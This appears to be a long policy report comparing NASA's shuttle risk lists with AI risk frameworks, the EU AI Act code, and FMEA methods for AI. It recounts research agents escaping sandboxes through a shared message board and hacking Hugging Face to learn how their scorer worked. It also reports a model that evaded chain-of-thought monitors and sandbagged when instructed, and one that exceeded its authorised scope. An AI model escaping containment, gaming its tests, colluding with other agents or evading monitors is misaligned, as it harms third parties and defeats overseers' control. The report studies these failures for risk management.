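The argument for release had to address both misuse of Astra by people and attacks by Astra itself. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Astra alone would still have complied about one time in 12, so OpenAI was also relying on its filters and the limits on access. To test for attacks, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted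 an attack in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra attempted none.

The monitoring evidence was less favorable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledges that Astra's notes were less likely than its predecessor's to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI released the model partly because it had not shown this behavior to a comparable degree without being instructed to.

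### A rating without a waiver

Both NASA and OpenAI rated a danger as serious, argued for going ahead, and left the decision to management. But NASA granted waivers for hardware that did not meet a requirement, while OpenAI claimed that Astra's safeguards satisfied its framework and did not exempt the model. In NASA's terms, OpenAI presented the danger as "controlled", although its framework also lets the chief executive accept any remaining risk.

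OpenAI also changed Astra before releasing it. Within a few weeks, it trained Astra to refuse more requests, added monitoring and restricted the most dangerous functions. NASA, by contrast, flew the booster joint for almost three years after the waiver without redesigning it.

A more basic difference is that Criticality 1 described the effect of a part's failure, while Astra was rated Critical for something it did well. Defenders want the same ability so that they can find flaws before attackers do, and removing it would have made OpenAI's product less valuable. Unlike a booster seal, a safeguard for such an ability has to distinguish between users and purposes.

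The burden of proof also differed. OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it could not rule out the higher rating, whereas in the dispute over the shuttle's robot arm, the side that wanted the higher ratings had to prove its case.

The framework's strictest rule had less effect than its wording suggests. It requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training in August but continued smaller-scale work, and on August 28 it restarted a large training run it had held back. It confirmed the Critical rating four days later, when the new safeguards were already in place. *Path to Astra* describes those safeguards but does not set out a standard as detailed as the framework's list of security controls for High models, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a Critical standard or defined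 it to match the safeguards it already had.

The framework had also stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 definitions.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A research model was mainly responsible for the July intrusion, and Astra was not involved. The research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1 and traces its behavior to training in May.

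OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep many of them off the internet and apart from one another. The sandboxes could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On May 12 an agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file, and agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. Two weeks later an agent used the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled the next incident did not know how significant these events were.

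That incident happened on July 4, when heavy use by the agents knocked out the server. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and the cybersecurity tests resumed. By July 8, the agents had a new board and were back on the internet.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, the agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. Agents stuck on their tasks began searching other companies' systems for help. One took control of an application on Modal, a cloud platform. Another found Hugging Face users' login credentials left exposed on the internet and shared them.

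Starting on July 11, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

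Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced its involvement on July 21. It says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

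METR and Redwood Research, another independent research firm, investigated the agents' behavior at OpenAI's request. METR reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. The two firms wrote a 91-page report, but OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

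### What the agents were after

METR concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to find out how their test's scorer worked. Early reports had suggested that they did it to steal the answers.

According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. Some had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and learned that a flag might not be enough, because the scorer could check whether the agent had exploited the intended flaw. They kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

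Some agents read the board, wrote in their notes that the activity was unethical, and refused to take part. Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" on the board. It treated the post as authorization, though nobody at OpenAI had given permission. A Hugging Face employee quoted in Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, but the agents still got into another company's servers.

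### Whether the list covered the intrusion

Cybersecurity was the obvious category for the intrusion. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in that category, and the research model was of similar scale. The events of July fit a warning in the framework's cybersecurity entry that a model able to act alone for long periods might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken OpenAI's control over every other risk.

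The duties in that entry fit the situation poorly. They require protection against misuse before outside release, and protection against the model's own misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI was not planning to release the research model, and the framework is unclear on whether hundreds of agents taking a test count as a deployment. The entry also requires security controls for any High model. OpenAI had validated the sandbox, but it did not run its production safeguards or chain-of-thought monitors on these tests.

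Part of the reason was the framework's own testing rule. OpenAI is supposed to test for dangerous abilities using the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because otherwise the test could underestimate what an attacker might get out of the model. The rule makes sense as a way of measuring ability, but it also means that OpenAI handles its most dangerous models with some of their restraints removed. The framework treats the test as evidence about risk but has no entry for harm caused by the test itself.

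Other parts of the intrusion fell under the research categories, which covered abilities OpenAI had only promised to study further. The agents showed long-range autonomy by acting for days without human direction, and they defeated the barriers around them, which resembles undermining safeguards. No category covered cooperation among hundreds of agents. The closest wording concerns a model colluding with the systems that oversee it, while these agents colluded with one another. Because they pooled their discoveries, testing a single agent would probably have underestimated what the group could do.

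The damage was also far below the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI could argue that its list was never meant to prevent an incident of this size. But the agents used abilities that could cause much greater harm elsewhere, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control.

OpenAI's tests suggest that the hazard came from the combination of model and test. The model had learned habits in training. During a training run that helped produce Internal Model 1, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat, which the training rewarded, and increasingly shared information without permission.

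The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and that may have been impossible. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. An agent that had no acceptable way to give up on such a task had a reason to keep looking for a way to solve it, even one that wasn't allowed.

Changing either the setting or the model greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. When it kept a bare test setting but replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with Astra, the attempts fell from 56 percent to none. The second result is weaker evidence because OpenAI designed the test around an incident it already understood, and UK government testers later saw a pre-release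 Astra attack targets outside its task in simulation. Still, the results indicate that the hazard depends on both the model and the setting.

A capability rating applies to the model alone, so it would have been the same if every task had been solvable and the package server had not existed. NASA's part-by-part analysis had the same limitation with foam.

### Changes after the intrusion

OpenAI changed its procedures before it changed its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes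 that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the July incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they would have breached Hugging Face. The test was fairly easy because OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve how well its monitoring recognized this kind of behavior.

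A real incident on September 20 was more informative. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. Monitoring flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, but isolation had failed again. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

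On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still writing the framework for it. The documentation would cover training, the stage at which the July agents had learned to cheat and communicate. The 2025 framework mostly did not cover that stage below the Critical level.

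By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also states that frontier training should run without live internet access. OpenAI had promised in August to revise the Preparedness Framework itself, but no new version appears among the posts from October 7 to November 9 on its *Safety* news page.

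### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

This is a clear case of findings stopping a release. With the booster joint, unfavorable test results had led NASA to issue a waiver instead. OpenAI had an easier decision in some ways. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and went on to release other models in the 6.1 series, whereas NASA would have had to ground the whole shuttle fleet.

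The reported reason concerned the model's behavior, but no tracked category has a threshold for staying within authorized scope. The framework covers such behavior only under safeguards, where a developer may argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions. If that argument fails, OpenAI has to rely on other protections or hold the model back. OpenAI has not said whether it reached the decision this way or applied a newer standard.

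Nor does withholding a model from the public remove every danger. The July intrusion involved a model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

### Outside checks and a proposed general limit

OpenAI has since let outsiders examine some of its work. In November it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as "embedded assessors". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face intrusion was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If that number is even roughly right, OpenAI has a substantial history of failures that its list of abilities has no place to record.

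The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Such access matters because the first warnings of the intrusion came from a team inside OpenAI whose observations did not reach the right people. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

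Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later proposed a different kind of threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news article of December 1, they want shared limits on general capability, which a company could exceed only after showing it had adequate safeguards. Perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, would be the main measure, alongside other tests. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

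A general limit would not require anyone to foresee a particular danger, so it could apply to a model like the one behind the July intrusion even if no category described what its agents would do. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures. Like the ratings it would supplement, perplexity measures only the model, so it would not have revealed the impossible tasks or the shared server.

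## The risk lists that European rules and outside reviewers ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose which dangers to track, but the European Union's AI Act now dictates part of that choice. The Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely through the EU. It presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

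The practical instructions are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Signing is voluntary, as the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, but companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with systemic risks. Meta is not on the list of signatories, so it must show that it complies in some other way.

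The experts who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the training threshold within a few years unless the Commission adjusted that threshold.

### Four named risks and a search for others

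Every signatory must assess its models for four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model makes attacks or accidents of these kinds easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

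In its own framework, OpenAI does not track persuasion and commits only to further study of nuclear risk. As a signatory, it still has to assess both.

The developer must also look for other risks by listing candidates under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. The developer then studies the nature and sources of each candidate and keeps the ones that are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to very capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

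An appendix lists 37 possible sources of risk to help with this step. Fourteen are things a model can do, ten are tendencies in its behavior, and thirteen concern its surroundings and how the developer distributes it. The list includes collusion with other AI models, access to tools, and weak infrastructure security, all of which contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion. The appendix could have prompted an analyst to consider cooperation among agents, which OpenAI's categories did not cover, but the analyst would still have had to imagine the form it took.

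For each risk it keeps, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. The chapter requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate". The developer then tests the model, works out the pathways to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm.

The European chapter requires estimates of likelihood, which NASA's Critical Items List did not contain. But developers can give these estimates in words, and one of the chapter's examples is "probability: unlikely". The National Research Council criticized NASA's 1987 ranking procedure for the same kind of wording.

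### Who decides what is acceptable

The chapter requires each developer to set and justify its own risk criteria in a document called a Safety and Security Framework. It does not set a maximum level of risk. For the four named risks, the criteria must include tiers based on what a model can do, comparable to the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI use. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

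The decision must include a safety margin because a model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, or someone may bypass or disable a safeguard. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, for example, a setting disabled the biological weapons filters for almost a year.

A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it, and then repeat the assessment. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says this process continues until every identified risk is at an acceptable level.

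The European chapter has no equivalent of a NASA waiver, which recorded that a part did not meet a requirement that the program's management had set. A developer that found its own criteria inconvenient could instead rewrite them and then pass. It would have to record the change and the reason in a changelog and give the new version to the regulator, but nothing would list the model as an exception.

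### What the regulator receives and what the public sees

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it must have submitted a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The signatory can redact only what national security law requires. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it sends an interim version without delay.

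The report's explanation of why the developer is proceeding is the part most like a retention rationale. The developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe how it made the decision, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The last requirement would have been useful at NASA, where the rationale for the booster joint did not mention temperature.

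The report must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. An outside expert can use the examples to judge whether a score means what the developer claims. The developer must also describe its safeguards and their limitations.

The chapter also requires a failure history. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, and a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days. It must later add an analysis of the root cause and any pattern of near misses, and take this record into account when it next searches for risks. NASA had no such link between the O-ring erosion and the booster joint's entry in the Critical Items List.

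Taken together, these duties cover much of what a risk register contains:

| Register column | What the European chapter requires |
|---|---|
| Description | Each systemic risk, with scenarios for how it could happen |
| Likelihood and severity | An estimate of both, in numbers or words |
| Owner | Executives responsible for managing systemic risks, though not necessarily one for each risk |
| Treatment | All safety and security measures, with the limitations of the safety measures |
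| Status | An updated report with a changelog, but no separate status for each risk |

A developer could build a register from this material, but the chapter does not require one. Signatories must keep records of their key decisions about risk, but they "need not collect" them in one place until the AI Office asks for them. The chapter also does not expressly require a developer to submit the longer list of candidate risks it considered and rejected.

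The reports should at least be more current than NASA's waivers. A developer must update its report if something seriously undermines the argument for accepting the risks, such as a new tool, a new use or an incident. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month.

The public sees much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The published summary of a Model Report needs only a high-level description of the results and the protective measures. Signatories need not publish one for a model that qualifies as at least as safe as one already assessed.

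### What the Commission can enforce

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

*Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* also allow the Commission to request documents, appoint independent experts to test a model, and request access to the model, including its source code. If the Commission's evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, it can request further safeguards. It can also request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

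The Commission can use these powers to penalize Meta for failing to assess and reduce systemic risks as the Act requires, but not simply for lacking a Model Report in the format of a code Meta never signed.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set of requests concerned safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, says the makers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties. The Commission has not named the companies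 that received the safety requests.

On paper, this is a stronger check than NASA's retention rationales received in the 1980s, but its strength in practice depends on the people reading the reports. In July 2025, the chapter's lead drafters urged the Commission to increase the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and open a whistleblower channel. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier. By August 2026, the office had opened a whistleblower channel and had the support of a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

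### How developers choose which risks to list

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, compared how eight developers identified risks. It found no public safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The other five had public frameworks, but they listed different risks and gave different reasons for their choices.

Under a policy it has since replaced, Anthropic named two main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI that does AI research by itself. It was still studying cyber operations. After consulting experts, it left out persuasion as "not yet sufficiently understood". Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and treated misalignment as an exploratory category. It attributed its selection to "early research" but described no formal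 method. Neither framework gives an outsider enough information to judge which company was right about persuasion.

Meta had the clearest method. It started from the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, worked back through the possible chains of causes, and identified threat scenarios that might be sufficient to produce each outcome. It included a scenario only if the harm was plausible, catastrophic, impossible with existing tools, and irreparable. Then it asked whether a model had the abilities the scenario required and whether the scenario depended on that model. NASA's hazard analysts also worked back from outcomes to causes when they drew fault trees.

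xAI grouped its risks under two headings, malicious use and loss of control. It then sorted more specific concerns by type: how easily people can trick a model into helping them, whether the model tends to behave badly (by deceiving users, for example), and whether it has abilities that are useful for both good and harm. The institute found no formal process behind these groups. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI did identify five critical steps at which its models should withhold detailed help, but it did not combine the steps into full scenarios. It was more precise about scale, defining a catastrophic event of malicious use by expected deaths and economic damage.

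Meta's approach makes each item easier to challenge, because a critic can point to a missing step in the chain or argue that an existing tool would do the same harm. Its weakness is that it starts from outcomes somebody has already thought of. Meta's most urgent outcomes all involved cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, so a model that deceived its overseers would come up only if it contributed to one of them. xAI's headings included that behavior from the start, but without a method behind the headings, a reader cannot tell what else xAI looked for.

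Meta's framework also comes closest to a list of separate entries. Its table lists catastrophic outcomes with threat scenarios and examples of the abilities that would enable them. One outcome is a break-in, automated from start to finish, at a corporate-sized network that follows the best security practices. Like a shuttle entry, each row links a cause to its worst effect. It would still be incomplete as a register entry, since the table has no columns for likelihood, owner or current status.

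### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

A larger study by the research group SaferAI examined the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed it for consistency.

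The criteria came from an earlier proposal by Campos and co-authors, which adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under that proposal, a developer first identifies known and unknown risks and models how each could lead to harm. It then states the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Because nobody can measure that risk directly, the developer uses pairs of indicators, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. If the danger indicator passes a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, or the developer pauses.

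Suppose a model scores above a set level on a test of hacking ability. The developer might then have to show that its filters stop a stated share of malicious requests before it can release the model. OpenAI's framework sets capability levels of this kind in its High and Critical thresholds but doesn't specify what share of malicious requests the filters must stop.

The results were low everywhere:

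| Area | Median | Highest-scoring company | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 28% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 51% |

The last column gives the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion. It shows that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another, particularly in governance.

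The most serious gap in risk identification was the search for unknown risks, where every company scored 10 percent or less before release. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta more credit because it holds workshops with experts to find new outcomes and scenarios. Stelling and colleagues also gave Meta's exercises credit, scoring them 50 percent, but counted them as monitoring after release. The two assessments are therefore closer than their headings make them look, and both found that most other frameworks included little designed to discover new kinds of danger.

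Most companies also failed to explain why they had left risks out. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10 percent on this. Cohere, which had the lowest overall score, did explain that it excluded nuclear risks and self-replication because research on them was immature. In most of the other frameworks, as in the booster joint's entry, readers cannot tell whether anyone considered the dangers that are missing.

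No framework gave probability or severity scores for its risk scenarios. Only Microsoft explicitly assigned risks to senior executives, and it was unclear whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was answerable for the risks or only advised on them.

These scores measure what companies promised in one type of document. The study did not count system cards or risk reports, and it assessed the Anthropic policy that version 3 replaced in February 2026. Anthropic's later risk reports do rate the danger from its models, though only in words such as "low". The scores can also overrate a process that works badly in practice or underrate a careful company that writes little down. The benchmark was deliberately ambitious. Siméon Campos, who led the proposal behind it, also co-wrote the study, and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. These limitations do not explain why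 even the best company scored almost nothing on unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to be cautious about making specific promises, since vague ones are harder to break.

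### Whether any developer publishes a register

Leading developers do not appear to publish working risk registers. Their frameworks define categories and thresholds, and their system cards and risk reports contain arguments about particular models, but none of these documents tracks each risk separately.

Among the companies in the SaferAI study, NVIDIA comes closest to having such a list. Its framework describes a "comprehensive repository of potential hazards" and links each hazard to the assets it affects. Stelling and colleagues gave NVIDIA 75 percent for tracking risks, a score that only OpenAI matched. But outsiders cannot learn from that description which hazards are in the repository or what the company has done about them.

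Companies may keep risk registers that they don't publish. NVIDIA's description suggests that at least one has something similar, and developers have a reason to keep it private, since a detailed list of unsolved weaknesses could help an attacker. Companies that signed the European chapter must hold most of the information a register would contain, and the AI Office can ask any of them for it, even if it isn't in a single table.

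## Attempts to break AI systems into hazards and failure modes

Anyone filling in a risk register for an AI system first has to decide what counts as an item. NASA's engineers could use the shuttle's parts, each of which already had a name, a drawing and a function. The shuttle's software had no such parts, and NASA left it out of the failure analysis. Researchers have since tried to apply failure analysis and related methods to AI systems, which are harder to divide into parts than the shuttle's software.

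### Why NASA left software off the list

The shuttle had five general-purpose computers. During liftoff and re-entry, four of them ran the same program and the fifth ran a backup program from a different company. The flight software had about half a million lines of code. According to the National Research Council, NASA staff considered all of it Criticality 1 and said they fixed each problem as soon as they found it. The council's 1988 committee was generally impressed. On average, only one error turned up after the pre-delivery inspection, and a software problem had disrupted only one mission, forcing NASA to call off a launch attempt.

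Giving every line of code the same rating doesn't help anyone decide which lines need the most checking. The committee recommended that NASA explore whether an FMEA of software was feasible. An analyst would divide the program into functional modules and consider how each could go wrong, for example through a wrong constant, a faulty algorithm or a missing symbol.

Five years later, in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), a second committee rejected the idea as neither practical nor useful. It reasoned that software doesn't fail randomly, as a valve can when it wears out, sticks or clogs. Software errors are mistakes of logic or design that are present from the time the code is written.

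The committee distinguished code that doesn't match its requirements from code that matches unsafe requirements. Unsafe requirements were the most common cause of accidents involving software. The first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 after its makers reused guidance software that had worked safely on the Ariane 4. An analyst would not find a broken part in such a case.

Backup software also protects less than a backup valve does. The shuttle's backup program used the same requirements and algorithms as the main one, so it could protect only against coding errors. Experiments had shown that programmers working separately often make the same mistakes, so even that protection was limited.

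The committee recommended hazard analysis instead. The analyst would start from a dangerous state of the vehicle, work out which software outputs could cause it, and trace those outputs to particular requirements and modules. The contractor TRW had done this for the shuttle in 1979 and identified 38 potentially hazardous software behaviors on the orbiter. When the committee asked about the analysis, nobody involved in developing the software seemed to know it existed. The only person who knew of it was a headquarters employee who had worked on it at TRW. NASA later made hazard analysis its starting point for software, according to *Implementing software safety in the NASA environment*. The paper describes the writing and review of requirements as the weakest link in the process.

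NASA also sometimes flew with known software errors, although it left software off the Critical Items List. The National Research Council found that the STS-52 mission in 1992 flew with waivers for known errors in the main flight program, three of which covered errors with a severity rating of 1N.

NASA eventually estimated the risk from software. Orr (2015) reports that NASA's risk model gave the first shuttle flight a 1 in 12 chance of losing the vehicle and crew. The model gave a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would cause a catastrophe during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. This figure treats a software error as one event, so it shows managers roughly how large the risk is but not which error to look for.

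### A failure-mode entry for deceptive alignment

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) surveys safety methods from other industries and sketches an AI example for each. Its FMEA example concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | The system's alignment mechanism, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback |
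| Failure mode | Deceptive alignment occurs |
| Cause | Training rewards outputs that trick human reviewers |
| Effect | The system takes harmful actions that nobody requested, in pursuit of its own goals, and causes economic or physical damage |

The component is a training method in which people rate a model's answers and training reinforces the kinds they prefer. A technician could inspect a landing gear strut between flights, but a finished model contains no separate alignment mechanism to inspect. An engineer could still examine the training procedure, including who the raters were, what they saw and which answers they rewarded.

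The failure mode, deceptive alignment, is the least useful cell because it describes no observable condition. It is a conclusion about what a model is trying to do, and a deceptively aligned model would behave well when it expected someone to check. The booster valve entry, by contrast, listed "fail to remain open" as its failure mode, and instruments on the booster measured the valve's position.

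The cause is the most useful cell because an engineer can test it. Developers could show reviewers persuasive wrong answers alongside plain correct ones and measure how often the reviewers prefer the wrong ones. However, rewarding persuasive wrong answers might only produce a model that is good at misleading reviewers. The effect also requires the model to have goals of its own, and the entry does not explain how it would acquire them.

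The effect ranges from a minor financial loss to a fatal accident. The entry does not specify what the system controls, so an engineer cannot narrow the effect down. The landing gear entry, by contrast, specified one vehicle, one phase of flight and one result.

Touzet and colleagues then extend the example to failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a related method that ranks failure modes. They rate the severity of deceptive alignment as catastrophic, its likelihood as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detecting it as extremely low. FMECA combines such ratings into a risk priority number, usually by multiplying three scores from 1 to 10, with a higher detection score for a failure that is harder to detect. Deceptive alignment would presumably score 10 for both severity and detection. Its total would be 200 if "low" likelihood means 2, and 400 if it means 4. A hazard that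 scored 7 on all three would total 343, so whether it ranked above or below deceptive alignment would depend on a likelihood that nobody has measured.

Touzet and colleagues offer the entry as a brief illustration, and their conclusion that the danger deserves more study does not depend on the exact score. But a manager could not use the entry to decide whether to release a particular model.

### Twelve failure modes for AI systems in use

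Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analyze a whole working system, including its documents, memory, tools, permissions and human overseers. Their "AI-FMEA" lists 12 failure modes, each with typical causes, signs that would reveal the failure, and controls. The table below shortens the signs and controls.

| Failure mode | Signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Drift: the inputs or the world change | More errors on a fixed set of check cases | Monitor for drift and test again |
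| Brittleness | Results change sharply when someone rewords a request | Structured inputs and a safe fallback mode |
| Overconfidence | Confident answers that are wrong | Calibrate confidence, decline to answer or ask a person |
| Hallucination | Missing citations or conflicts with sources | Check the evidence behind an answer |
| Unsound reasoning | Actions that don't match the plan | Check the reasoning before the system acts |
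| Unsafe actions | Attempts to use credentials or run destructive commands | Minimal permissions, independent approval and a way to undo actions |
| Tool or environment failure | A surge in tool errors | Monitor tools and cut off faulty ones |
| Corrupted or outdated memory | Repeated use of stale information | Filter new memories and let old ones expire |
| Information loss between agents | Important facts disappear when agents hand over work | Structured handovers with extracts from the sources |
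| Harmful group behavior among agents | Conformity, deadlock or apparent collusion | Arbitration and preservation of dissenting views |
| Traps set by an adversary | Information of suspicious origin | Isolation and simulated attacks |
| Failure to contain a test | Traffic leaving the test environment | Approved destinations and automatic isolation |

These entries are more practical than the one for deceptive alignment because most describe something an engineer can observe in a log. For example, an engineer can count attempts to run destructive commands without first determining why the model made them.

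Pan and colleagues also assign each failure mode to one or more of four levels. At the first level, a technical component such as the model or its data fails. At the second, the agent's working loop goes wrong, for instance because it skips a check or doesn't stop. At the third, the agent breaks a rule about authorization, honesty or safety. The fourth covers networks of agents and how people govern them. One incident can involve all four levels, as Pan and colleagues illustrate with agents that escaped from cybersecurity tests. Each entry in the shuttle list covered one failure of one part, so the list would have needed several entries for such an event.

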